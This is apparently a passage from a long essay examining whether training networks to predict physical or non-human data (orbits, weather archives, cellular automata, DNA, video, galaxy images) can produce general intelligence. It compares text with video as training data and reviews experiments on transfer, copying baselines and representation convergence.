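The training data for the orbital transformer of Vafa and colleagues included 10 million simulated sequences. If each set of masses and orbits is a task, that is hundreds of times the threshold in the regression experiment, and the transformer did predict new solar systems well. If a task is a kind of problem, there are very few. The network has to track which planet comes next, estimate the shape of its orbit, and work out how far it moves in each step. Even a generous count might reach only 20. A recording of our own Solar System has only eight planets, whose orbits a network could store.

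An orbit predictor learns from context in a limited sense. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) define in-context learning as a fall in loss as the input gets longer, and argue that good next-step prediction produces it whenever earlier items carry information about later ones. The effect is absent for coin tosses and largest when sequences come from several different sources, because the network then has to work out which source it is seeing. Under this definition, inferring a star's mass from a planet's first few positions counts as in-context learning.

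The skills needed to predict a weather archive are harder to count. Forty years of data at six-hour intervals gives about 58,000 snapshots of the globe, or some 2,900 separate five-day spells, each containing many weather systems. The skills would include predicting the daily cycle of heating, sea breezes, fronts, monsoons and cyclones, and how mountains affect each of them. A few hundred skills seems a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

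The archive may also contain too few examples of some atmospheric patterns for a network to learn them. It includes only around ten El Niños, the periodic warmings of the tropical Pacific that affect weather worldwide, and a network may need many more. Training on the same archive again wouldn't help much. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the skills model, assumes that repeated passes over the same data create no new rare skills.

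Nobody has a reliable count for text either. Michaud and colleagues found recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list, but they chose the number of groups in advance, so their result can't show how many skills there are. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks. But text includes arithmetic, legal argument, computer code, chess commentary, and reasoning about orbits and weather. It very probably contains more kinds of problem than a weather archive, which contains more than a table of orbits, and this ranking is much more certain than any of the counts.

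### Can physical data be diverse enough?

Defenders of the claim can reply that orbits are an unfairly narrow example. Physical data could span many systems, at scales from molecules to galaxies, recorded by many instruments. The best evidence that such variety helps comes from artificial data. *Panda* (2025) describes a network trained to forecast chaotic systems, drawn from a collection of 20,000. Its developers built eight training sets with the same total number of time points, ranging from a few systems with many starting points each to many systems that each appeared once. The error on 9,300 unseen systems fell as the number of training systems rose.

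This can carry over to real measurements. *ChaosNexus* (2025), a similar network trained on artificial chaotic systems, forecast weather without training on any weather data, and did better than rival networks trained on up to 473,000 samples from the same weather system. Networks trained on much larger collections of general time series did worse than those trained on chaotic systems, so the kind of variety mattered more than the size of the collection.

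These results are good evidence that training on physical data doesn't have to produce a model competent at only one system. They don't support the paper's description of the network as having "a universal understanding of complex dynamics", because every task was to continue a series of numbers and the researchers chose which systems to include. A larger collection could add very different problems, such as inferring a molecule's structure from its spectrum or an earthquake's location from distant vibrations, and genome models already show some in-context learning without human language. The mechanism doesn't rule out general ability emerging from such data. But someone has to assemble the collection, because a single recording of nature usually contains only a small part of that range of problems.

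For the argument to hold, a "sufficiently complex" domain must keep producing new kinds of problem, each often enough for the network to learn from it. The problems must also have enough in common that a shared method is more efficient than separate solutions, and the input must contain enough clues to tell them apart. Data can be plentiful, chaotic or hard to compress without meeting these conditions, as with video from a webcam pointed at the sky, however long it runs. A collection drawn from every branch of science might meet them, but the claim would then be the much less surprising one that a system becomes general by practising on a general range of problems.

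## Testing whether learned skills carry over to other domains

The strongest evidence that prediction can make a system more general comes from networks that trained on data with no human content and then did better at other tasks. If predicting only rows of on-off cells makes a network better at chess, it must have learned something that isn't specific to cells.

Showing that learned skills carry over to other domains requires comparing the trained network with three others. The first is an untrained network of the same design, because even a network with random weights can be useful once someone trains a small output layer on top of it. The second is trained on the same data in shuffled order, which keeps the symbols but destroys the patterns. The third gets the same amount of training on ordinary text, since almost any training may be better than none. The new tasks also have to be unlike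 the training data.

Even with all these controls, faster learning doesn't show that the network already has an ability in the new domain. Knowing Latin will probably help someone learn Italian faster, but it doesn't mean they can already speak it. Faster learning still supports the claim, because general intelligence includes learning new tasks well. But if prediction alone gives a network a general understanding of the world, the network should be able to do something outside its domain without further training.

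### From automata to shape puzzles and chess

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks with the GPT-2 design, each to predict the later rows of a different elementary cellular automaton, the family of eight-bit rules that includes rule 54. They then froze each network and trained only a new input layer and a new output layer on other tasks. One was an easy puzzle in which squares changed colour in a fixed order. Another was a hard puzzle in which shapes changed colour, turned and moved all at once. A third was to predict the next move in chess games between strong players.

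Networks trained on more complex automata generally did better on the new tasks. The correlation between the automaton's complexity and the score was 0.73 for the easy puzzle, 0.39 for the hard one and 0.44 for chess. Complexity therefore accounted for about half of the variation between rules on the easy puzzle, but less than a fifth on the other two tasks. Some of the most chaotic rules gave poor results, and the team concludes that rules somewhere between order and randomness work best. When they shuffled the rows in the training data, the networks learned the easy puzzle much more slowly, so the way the patterns developed over time mattered.

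The next row of an automaton depends only on the current one, yet networks trained on complex rules also learned to pay considerable attention to earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to use this history is what helped the networks on the other tasks. If so, training on prediction can teach a network more than the data require, which gives the claim some support.

The team goes much further and conjectures that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". Their results don't support a claim that strong. With enough training, the networks generally solved both puzzles almost perfectly, so the puzzle scores measure how quickly they reached 80% accuracy. Everything the networks knew about chess came from the chess games in the second stage. The team also didn't train a network on text for comparison, so we can't tell whether automata were a particularly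 good preparation or just better than nothing.

### Brackets and the skill of looking things up

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) examined which skills carry over. Procedural data are sequences generated by a simple algorithm, such as sorted lists, copied strings or correctly nested brackets. They trained small transformers on one kind of procedural data at a time and then on a test task. In one task, the network was given 30 pairs of symbols, followed by the first symbol of one pair, and had to produce the second. Networks trained only on the task reached 10% accuracy, while those first trained on brackets reached 98%.

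This makes sense because predicting which bracket should close next requires looking back for the last one that is still open, and finding the other half of a pair is a similar kind of lookup. Other data helped with other skills. For example, training on rule 110, another elementary automaton, helped networks add numbers written in reverse. No single kind of data was best for everything, so the networks seem to have acquired specific skills more than a general ability to learn.

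Jiang and colleagues used good controls for these small networks. When they shuffled the symbols within the training sequences, the advantage disappeared. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) raises another possible explanation, that training on simple data only brings the weights to a better overall size. Jiang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and accuracy fell sharply.

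Sometimes the network did better when the team kept only part of what it had learned. After the team trained it on copying, keeping only the attention layers, which relate each item to earlier ones, made it 80 percentage points more accurate on the lookup task than keeping the whole network. The other layers had evidently learned things about the copying data that reduced accuracy on the lookup task.

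The team then trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on a small amount of procedural data, made up of meaningless sequences, before the usual training. These models reached the same loss as ordinary ones with only 55% of the web text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the mathematics.

### Automata before text

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a richer kind of automaton. Each cell in a 12 by 12 grid had one of ten states, and a small neural network with random weights determined how the grid changed. Every training sequence used a new random network, so a language model could predict the grid only by working out the rule from the earlier steps. The team removed the most repetitive sequences by discarding those that a standard compression program could shrink a lot.

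They trained models on 164 million tokens of this material and then on text. Their results are in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between eight equally likely tokens. These are the results for models with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Trained first on | Web text | Computer code | Mathematics |
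|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.66 | 1.92 | 8.11 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 1.84 | 7.70 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 1.85 | 7.91 |
| General web text | 14.69 | 1.89 | 8.14 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 | 1.89 | 8.16 |

For web text, the drop in perplexity from 14.66 to 13.82 is a small change in loss, from 3.87 to 3.79 bits per token. But the model that started with automata ended up with a perplexity about 5% lower than another model, even when the team gave that other model ten times as much text in the first stage.

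Lee and colleagues think automata help because every sequence requires the model to infer a hidden rule, whereas a model that starts with text spends its early training on superficial word patterns. This fits the finding that networks learn to work out solutions when they see enough different tasks. Lee and colleagues also looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. They set the threshold for counting a head as an induction head so that 1% of heads in untrained networks passed. About 22% of heads passed in networks trained on automata.

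The gains in reasoning were less impressive. After further training on school mathematics problems, the automaton-first model solved 4.4% on a single attempt, compared with 3.8% for the model without preparation. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it got 36.5% right within four attempts, compared with 25.9% for the other model. But on a single attempt, it scored slightly lower, at 15.0% compared with 15.4%.

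In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that much of this advantage may come from a poor starting point for the ordinary models. They repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model. In the original setup, the random numbers that represent each token before training had a typical size of 1, and starting with automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. When they reduced the typical size to 0.02, the ordinary model's perplexity fell by 9.0%, and they could no longer detect a difference between the two kinds of model. They did not search again for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so a small benefit could remain.

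They then varied how much text the models received. With 50 or 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a person may learn from, models that started with automata or brackets still beat even the best ordinary model. By a billion tokens the advantage was gone. Automata and brackets probably teach real skills, but ones that a model can also learn from a billion tokens of text.

In these experiments, the models received the automaton data as extra training. When Stern and colleagues fixed the total amount of computation, replacing some of the text with automata, brackets or other artificial data never improved text prediction. This was true even when the ordinary model had only 100 million tokens of text and was trained on them repeatedly, and also for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

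The models also became worse at predicting their original training data as soon as training switched to text. Mixing a little of that data in throughout training prevented this, but didn't reliably improve the predictions of text. Stern and colleagues take this decline as a sign that the skills themselves were fading. A model could lose the ability to predict automata and still keep some general skill it had learned from them, but they point out that predictions of computer code also got worse, even though most of the tokens in code keep appearing in ordinary text.

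The dispute isn't settled. Lee and colleagues found that the gain on educational web text grew from 4% to 6% as models went from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, while all of Stern and colleagues' models had fewer than a billion. Jiang and colleagues' text results need the same check, because shuffling the trained weights showed that their arrangement matters, but not that a trained network beats an untrained one with well-chosen starting values. A better starting point probably doesn't fully explain the jump from 10% to 98% on the lookup task.

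These studies also measured performance after further training on the new task, and none of the networks could read sentences before training on them. The results therefore can't show that a network had any ability outside its original domain before the further training.

### Forecasting without retraining, or copying

Some forecasting networks work on new systems without further training. *Panda* is a good example because it has only 21 million parameters and was trained entirely on simulations. Its developers made new systems from 129 known chaotic ones by changing their constants at random and joining pairs so that one system drove the other. They kept 20 of the original systems, and every system derived from them, out of training, so the test systems were not just close variants of the training ones.

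Every training system had three variables, but the network could also forecast systems with more. It made competitive forecasts of real recordings, including those of a worm's movements, electronic circuits and turbulent flow. It also forecast partial differential equations, which it had never trained on. These equations describe quantities that vary across space as well as time, such as the flow of a fluid.

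This transfer is more impressive than faster learning because the developers didn't adjust the network for the new systems, but it doesn't require an understanding of worms or fluids. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes a much simpler way to forecast an unfamiliar system. The method takes the last few readings, finds the most similar stretch earlier in the recording, and copies whatever came next. If the readings are 3, 7, 8, 1, 3, 7, 8, the forecast is 1, because 1 came after the earlier 7, 8.

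This copying method has no trained weights and uses no physics. Zhang and Gilpin compared it with six forecasting networks on 135 chaotic systems, and it beat all six networks at predicting the next readings and at reproducing the systems' long-run behaviour. Chronos, one of the networks, often used the same copying strategy, while the forecasts of others drifted towards the average. Success on an unfamiliar physical system is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the network does clearly better than copying.

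*Panda* was not among the six networks. Its developers, who include Gilpin, chose a design meant to avoid copying, but the design alone doesn't show how the trained network makes its forecasts. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested it on a simulated food chain. *Panda* predicted several cycles accurately, but over longer periods its forecasts could drift towards a constant value, and it did not reliably detect when the system would collapse. A network that had inferred the food chain's equations should have done better.

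Copying also helps explain transfer in the opposite direction, from text to physical data. Language models trained only on text can forecast physical measurements reasonably well. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this is because the induction heads that form during training on text can also match and copy patterns in numbers. Training on text and training on physical data may well produce some of the same mechanisms. But matching and copying work on both because they ignore what the symbols stand for, so they are not a form of understanding either the text or the data.

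*Panda* cites a 2024 study by McCabe and colleagues, who trained transformers on physical simulations governed by a range of partial differential equations, so that a single network would represent them all in a common form. Such training could show that learning about one physical process helps with another, which would be valuable for science. That result would bear on general intelligence only if the network could also do something other than continue a simulation.

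### A DNA model that works out rules

The result closest to what the claim requires comes from Evo 2, a model of DNA. It learned mainly by predicting the next letter in genetic sequences, which use only the letters A, C, G and T. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, making it comparable in scale to a mid-sized language model. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Evo 2 could learn new rules from examples without changing its weights.

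The researchers wrote 100 rules that each turn one string of eight 0s and 1s into another. A rule might reverse the string, shift it, or swap every 0 and 1. To show a rule to Evo 2, they replaced the two digits with two letters chosen at random. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, the swap rule turns AACACCCA into CCACAAAC. They gave the model up to 128 examples of a rule, then tested whether it could apply the rule to a new string. They gave the same problems to Qwen3 language models, using random digits in place of letters.

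With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 got more than 40% of the answers exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model tested got almost 35%. All three did better than always guessing the most common answer in the examples. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples. With a single example, Evo 2 was much worse than guessing, so it was inferring the task from the examples.

Here too, a model could find a similar string among the examples and copy its answer. There are only 256 possible strings, so 128 examples cover half of them, and a new string differs by a single letter from about four of the examples on average. Copying works for many rules that depend on only one or two positions, but never for the swap rule, because every string has a different answer and the right one isn't among the examples. The largest Evo 2 model got the swap rule right in five of eight trials,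 and Qwen3 in none. Evo 2 can't have copied those five answers from the examples, though eight trials are very few.

This ability is outside biology and was already present after training on DNA. None of the automaton studies found such an ability. It is very limited, however. Accuracy was only about 20% for rules that depend on all eight positions, and the version with 40 billion parameters did hardly better than the one with 7 billion.

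Breslow and colleagues describe their finding as an existence proof and don't claim that Evo 2 learns from examples better than Qwen3. The format may have favoured Evo 2, which was trained almost entirely on long strings of a few letters. Qwen3 repeated a string unchanged in only one of eight trials here, though it does so easily in a more familiar layout. When the team used 0s and 1s instead, Qwen3's performance rose so sharply that the comparison was no longer fair, because it had already learned about binary strings from text. Qwen3 had evidently learned facts from text as well as ways of handling sequences, and the team designed the experiment to measure only the latter.

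There was also no control trained on shuffled or artificial DNA, so we know that training on genomes can produce this ability, but not which feature of genomes is responsible.

### Does someone have to have solved the problem first?

An online forum argument about the limits of prediction centered on a similar case, models trained on protein sequences. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of building block, usually written as letters, and a model that predicts missing letters can learn a lot about biology. One commenter said this works only because evolution had already solved the problems. Cells with proteins that didn't work left fewer descendants, so the surviving sequences record solutions, much as a library records human thinking. A model trained on random strings of the same letters would learn no biology.

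The other commenter agreed about random strings but denied that anyone or anything has to have figured something out first. In this commenter's view, what a predictor can learn depends on the processes that produced the data, and these needn't be intelligent, because the universe leaves traces of how it behaves. The first commenter replied that human intelligence is the process that produced the richest data we have.

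Random strings of letters, like coin tosses, give a predictor nothing to learn. Their contrast with proteins shows that evolution put structure into proteins, but not that structure can come only from evolution or intelligence. Automata don't solve problems, yet networks trained on them did better on other tasks, at least when they had little other training.

Starlight has structure too. A star's mass, age and composition largely determine its brightness and colour, so a network can learn astrophysics from stars even though no process selected them for being good at anything. The second commenter is right on this point. The fact that nothing had to solve a problem to produce the starlight is no reason to dismiss recordings of the sky.

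But evolution adds variety as well as structure. One protein carries oxygen, another digests food and another copies DNA, and each needs a sequence that suits its function. A protein database therefore records solutions to thousands of different problems in one alphabet. Stars have no such functions, and the same few physical laws govern all of them. A network can learn those laws in depth from starlight, but it gets much less practice at moving between different kinds of problems. The argument for stars is weaker because their data offer less variety, not because physical processes are unintelligent.

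It is less clear that Evo 2's ability to learn rules depends on solved problems. Genomes contain many repeated stretches, so a model can predict them much better by detecting that a sequence has appeared before, perhaps in a slightly altered form. Copying and mutation would produce such repeats even if the copies were useless. Researchers could test whether selection matters by training a network on simulated DNA that is copied, mutated and rearranged but never selected for usefulness. If that network could also infer the swap rule, selection would not be necessary for this kind of skill.

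The same test would work on physical data. Breslow and colleagues suggest looking for in-context learning in models of physics simulations and climate projections, and a network trained on the changing brightness of stars would also work. Low and high readings would replace the 0s and 1s. The swap rule would be especially useful here, because a network that can only find an earlier pattern and repeat what followed will fail to apply it.

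## Comparing human text with video of the physical world

Rich data alone does not seem to be enough for prediction to produce capable systems. Video records how things fall, spill, break and get in each other's way, and books describe only a little of this. Yet as of 2026, language models write software and prove theorems, and no video model can do nearly as wide a range of tasks.

The roboticist Sergey Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, thinks the reason is that people have already observed the world, found useful ways to think about it, and written down the results. A network that predicts their writing can reconstruct some of that thinking without having to discover it. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A network that predicts video has to learn how the world works from observation instead, as people somehow do, and we may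 not yet have a training method good enough for that.

Levine argues that next-token prediction works so well on text because human minds had already done the difficult thinking that the text records. This explanation counters the inference that the method must resemble the way the mind learns because something so simple produces such mind-like abilities. Physicists trust Hooke's law on similar grounds, because one simple equation predicts how a spring oscillates. If Levine is right, the success of language models is weak evidence about how well prediction would work on data that doesn't record human thought.

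A forum commenter raised a more practical objection to Sutskever's view that predicting tokens well requires understanding the reality behind them. The commenter asked why companies go to such lengths to collect human text if they could get an equally good world model by spending the same computation on any other real-world data, such as random video and radio signals. The commenter granted that training on such recordings could probably work in principle, but thought it would be very inefficient.

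The comparison with today's language models is also not quite fair, because after pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to train them on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 rarely publish scores from before this stage, so outsiders can't tell how much of the models' reasoning comes from prediction. But some of text's advantage was present before reinforcement learning. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 after pretraining alone, could already pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input.

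### Three explanations for the advantage of text

Levine's argument doesn't settle which feature of text makes it such good training data. One possible explanation is that text is dense in abstractions. The sentence "The bridge closed because ice had cracked a bearing" gives a cause that hours of footage might not reveal. The writer has already picked out the objects that matter and left out the rest. The higher epiplexity of text is consistent with this explanation.

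Text also covers a huge range of tasks, and task variety led small networks to compute solutions instead of memorizing them.

The remaining explanation is that people write out the steps of their reasoning. A network predicting the answer to 37 × 24 straight after the question must do the whole calculation at once. If the text first works out that 37 × 20 is 740 and 37 × 4 is 148, each prediction is much easier, and the network is trained on a method it can use for other calculations. Footage of a finished bridge, by contrast, contains none of the engineer's calculations.

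Ordinary text has all three features, so comparing it with ordinary video can't separate them. Researchers would have to change one at a time:

- To test density, they could turn video into compact lists of objects, positions and speeds, without adding new subjects or any human reasoning. If a network trained on the lists reasoned much better than one trained on the frames, density was a large part of the problem.
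- To test range, they could train a language model on an enormous amount of text about one subject, such as weather bulletins. That text is still dense and written by people, so a model that stayed narrow would point to range.
- To test written reasoning, they could delete the intermediate steps from a general collection of text but keep the questions and conclusions.

Density alone can't be enough. A table of planetary coordinates is about as compact as a description of the Solar System can be, but a model could learn about only one subject from it.

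### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case for video in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024. He estimated that a large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, over 50 times as much as the language model gets. In talks in 2025, he used 2 megabytes per second and a larger training set for the language model, which made the two totals about equal, at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text.

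Most of what reaches the eye, though, is either noise or the same as a moment ago. The child also chooses where to look, drops things to see what happens, and spends most of her day with people who talk to her. Her success shows that a learner can become generally intelligent without reading, but not that it could do so by watching recordings. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether passively observed video is enough or whether a system must also act on its environment.

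According to The Decoder, a team from Meta and New York University calls text a lossy compression of reality and says that language models have learned to describe the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave without seeing the objects that cast them. That is true, but much of what writers leave out, such as the exact texture of a wall, would be useless to a predictor.

LeCun thinks the trouble with video comes from predicting raw pixels, not from physical data themselves. Suppose a ball rolls behind a tree on a windy day. Nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and the leaves cover far more of the picture than the ball. A network that has to predict every pixel therefore gets most of its loss from the leaves, and very little from failing to predict where the ball comes out. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann says that a transformer that predicts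 pixels the way language models predict words "quickly devolves into images that just look like noise".

LeCun's alternative is V-JEPA, which *A Survey* (2025) describes as learning abstract representations by predicting missing parts of videos. One part of the system, the encoder, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers. Another part predicts the list for a hidden piece from the lists for the visible ones. The encoder can leave the leaves out of its lists and keep the ball. (It could also cheat by giving every video the same list, which would make prediction trivial, so the training method has to prevent this.)

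Some good evidence suggests that the choice of prediction target matters. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Garrido, LeCun and colleagues that used pairs of clips, one of which showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. V-JEPA's prediction error tended to be larger for the impossible clip, while networks that predicted pixels and language models that could take video as input did little better than chance. However, knowing that objects don't vanish falls far short of general reasoning.

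The original argument also applies only partly to V-JEPA. That argument depends on the predictor having to account for everything predictable in the data. If the encoder can discard some of that information, a low loss no longer shows that the system has captured what matters.

Sitzmann's group still trained its models to predict frames but changed the training method. It combined next-step prediction with diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps, and its models can keep generating stable video. Pixel prediction therefore failed early on partly because of the training method, which is a reason not to conclude too much from video's slow start.

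### Bouncing balls and swinging lamps

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn physical laws by training them on simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell. Each generator saw the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and had to produce the rest. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the generator with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the team's measuring tool gave even on the true videos. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the error rose to 0.427, and neither more data nor larger networks fixed this.

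The team concluded that the generators were imitating the closest training example. In one test, the training videos showed only fast balls, moving in both directions. When the test video began with a slow ball, the generator sometimes made it turn around. In another test, the training videos contained red balls and blue squares, and a red square in a test video could turn into a ball. When a new case resembled several training examples, colour influenced the output most, followed by size, speed and shape.

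The models were much better at combining familiar things in new ways. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight objects and kept some combinations out of training. As the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of generated scenes that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%.

As with the orbits, a network can reach the entropy floor on these training videos without learning even a law as simple as "the ball keeps its speed". Peike Li, in an online essay, objects that the experiment used small diffusion models in a toy two-dimensional world. He expects models that predict the next state from earlier ones to close the gap with enough scale, as language models did. This is untested, but he is right that the experiment is weak evidence about much larger networks.

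Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, took six large generators already trained on general video and trained them further, using 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators were given the ceiling's motion and had to produce the lamp's swing. Their training loss included no physical law. Before this training, none of them could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, the best one, Wan, was off by an average of less than one pixel in unseen cases, including buildings and hanging objects absent from the training videos.

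The most interesting test used a subtle effect. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period for very small swings and θ is the starting angle in radians. If a swing from 10° takes 2 seconds, one from 60° takes about 2.14. The lamps in the training videos mostly made small swings, and the effect accounted for only 0.74% of their motion (measured by squared displacement). Even so, five of the six generators reproduced it when the team showed them two seconds of a true swing. A generator that simply copied the most common motion would have kept the period constant.

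When the team gave the generators only a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, only Wan made it swing correctly, and only in three of four runs. The generator Hunyuan left the lamp frozen in the air, but it produced the correct swing when given two seconds of motion. So a video model can fail a physics test because it can't infer the starting state, even when it has learned the law.

This is good evidence that predicting video can teach a network a law that barely affects its loss, but the law concerns only one kind of system. The generators had also already seen a vast amount of video and still needed training on that system.

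In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three open generators, without extra training, for specific physics, such as a ball thrown under stronger or weaker gravity. They calculated the strength of gravity from the generated motion. In two of the three, the result depended on the random seed, the number that starts generation, and not on the request. With one seed, a ball might always fall under the same wrong gravity whatever the prompt asked for. This fits neither a learned law nor copying the nearest example. It may reflect a failure to connect the request with the motion. Khanbayov and Kurban also acknowledge that their simple drawings are very unlike the generators' training data.

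Other recent tests show that video models' grasp of physics is uneven. *Apple-π* (2026) found that the models generally do worse when several laws apply in succession, because each motion has to start from where the previous one ended. In clips from *Principia* (2026), one generator correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling to the finish ahead of a hollow one, but wrongly showed two colliding blocks travelling the same distance.

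### What Veo 3 can do without training for it

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the strongest case for generality from video. They gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the video it produced solved a task the model had not been trained for. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured systematically.

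Veo 3 could do an impressive range of tasks, including outlining objects, removing backgrounds, showing which things float, and moving a red dot through a maze. It solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released only months earlier. Veo 3 was worse at abstract patterns. When it was shown an example of a change and asked to apply it to a new object, it could handle changes of colour and size but did worse than random guessing on rotations and reflections.

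Some of these figures make the model look better than it is. Allowing ten attempts helps a lot, since a system that solved any given maze on one attempt in seven would succeed within ten attempts about 78% of the time. For the 62 tasks judged by eye, the team counted a single success in twelve attempts as a sign of ability. On the other hand, Veo 3 had no later training on such tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues compare it to a language model that has only been pretrained, so GPT-3 is a fairer comparison than the chatbots of 2026.

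The instructions were in English, and a language model rewrote them before they reached the video generator. The team thinks that the solution to a sudoku probably came from this language model. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the problems from the picture alone, so the video generator probably helped to solve them. The results still depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one symmetry test, the best prompt scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a similar worry about physics. When a generated apple falls, the model may understand the scene, or it may be following a prompt that says the apple falls.

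The maze results also show that text's advantage, though large, depends heavily on the form of the problem. When mazes were given as typed characters, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on 9 × 9 ones, and it struggled with mazes given as pictures. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* likewise notes that language models' skill at adapting to new problems has not carried over well to visual ones.

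### Do networks converge on the same picture of the world?

Supporters of the claim could reply to Levine with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which proposes that large networks trained on different data are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality that produced the data. Quanta Magazine explains the name by comparing the data to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of the world outside. If networks trained on text and on pictures arrive at the same representation, networks trained on video or starlight might arrive at it too, without copying human thought.

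Researchers test this by showing two networks the same objects and comparing which ones each network represents as similar. For a given galaxy, they might list the ten galaxies that each network represents as most similar to it. If six appear on both lists, the score is 0.6.

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, did this with eleven families of networks, most of them trained on everyday pictures. Larger networks generally gave better estimates of a galaxy's redshift, mass and rate of star formation. The networks that gave better estimates also agreed more on which galaxies were neighbours, though not on the overall arrangement. This supports a weaker, "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, which predicts only local agreement. The result also shows transfer from the human world to the sky, but the dispute is about transfer in the opposite direction.

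In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the representations of 22 networks and got better results than any single network on 19 of 21 measures. They had reasoned that if each network represents the same structure with some noise, combining the representations should reduce the noise. But combining them would also help if each network had learned something different, so the result doesn't show that the networks converged.

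In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) asked whether agreement of this kind has any practical use. They compared 36 networks on pairs of observations of the same galaxies from different telescopes, and found significant local agreement somewhere in the network in all 139 comparisons. They then fitted a formula that estimated redshift from a network's representation of one survey and applied it unchanged to the other. The average R² was 0.50 within a survey, but R² was negative in every case across surveys. At the median of −1.43, the squared errors were 2.43 times as large as those from always guessing the average redshift.

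Two street maps of the same town show how this can happen. If one has north at the top and the other has east, the bakery is next to the bank on both, but the harbour is at the top of the page on only one. Fitting a new formula for the second survey would solve much of the problem, so the information about redshift is present, but the networks store it in different forms.

Even an identical representation would not give two networks the same abilities. To prove a theorem or plan a journey, a network needs procedures that use its representation, and comparing lists of neighbours doesn't test for those. A vision network and a language model may both place wolves closer to dogs than to teapots, but only the language model can explain why dogs bark at the postman. The hypothesis predicts convergence among networks that train on many kinds of task. It gives no reason to think that a network trained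 only on starlight would represent contracts or diseases.

### Video with people in it

Much of the video these systems train on shows people doing things such as cooking, repairing bicycles or working out sums on blackboards. A network can predict the next few seconds better if it represents what they are trying to do. Video of people therefore contains some thinking to copy, though a camera misses most of the steps. One video model with 300 million parameters learned to play Go at the level of a strong professional without search or rewards. The physics of a Go board is trivial, so the model had to learn how to choose good moves.

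Veo 3's range is therefore weak evidence about physical data. A cleaner test would be to train one generator on ordinary video and another on the same amount of footage of things such as waves, clouds, forests and animals, with no people or anything people made. If both could solve mazes, physical data would look much more promising. Apart from the astronomers' choices of what to record, a sky survey contains even less behaviour than the second collection.
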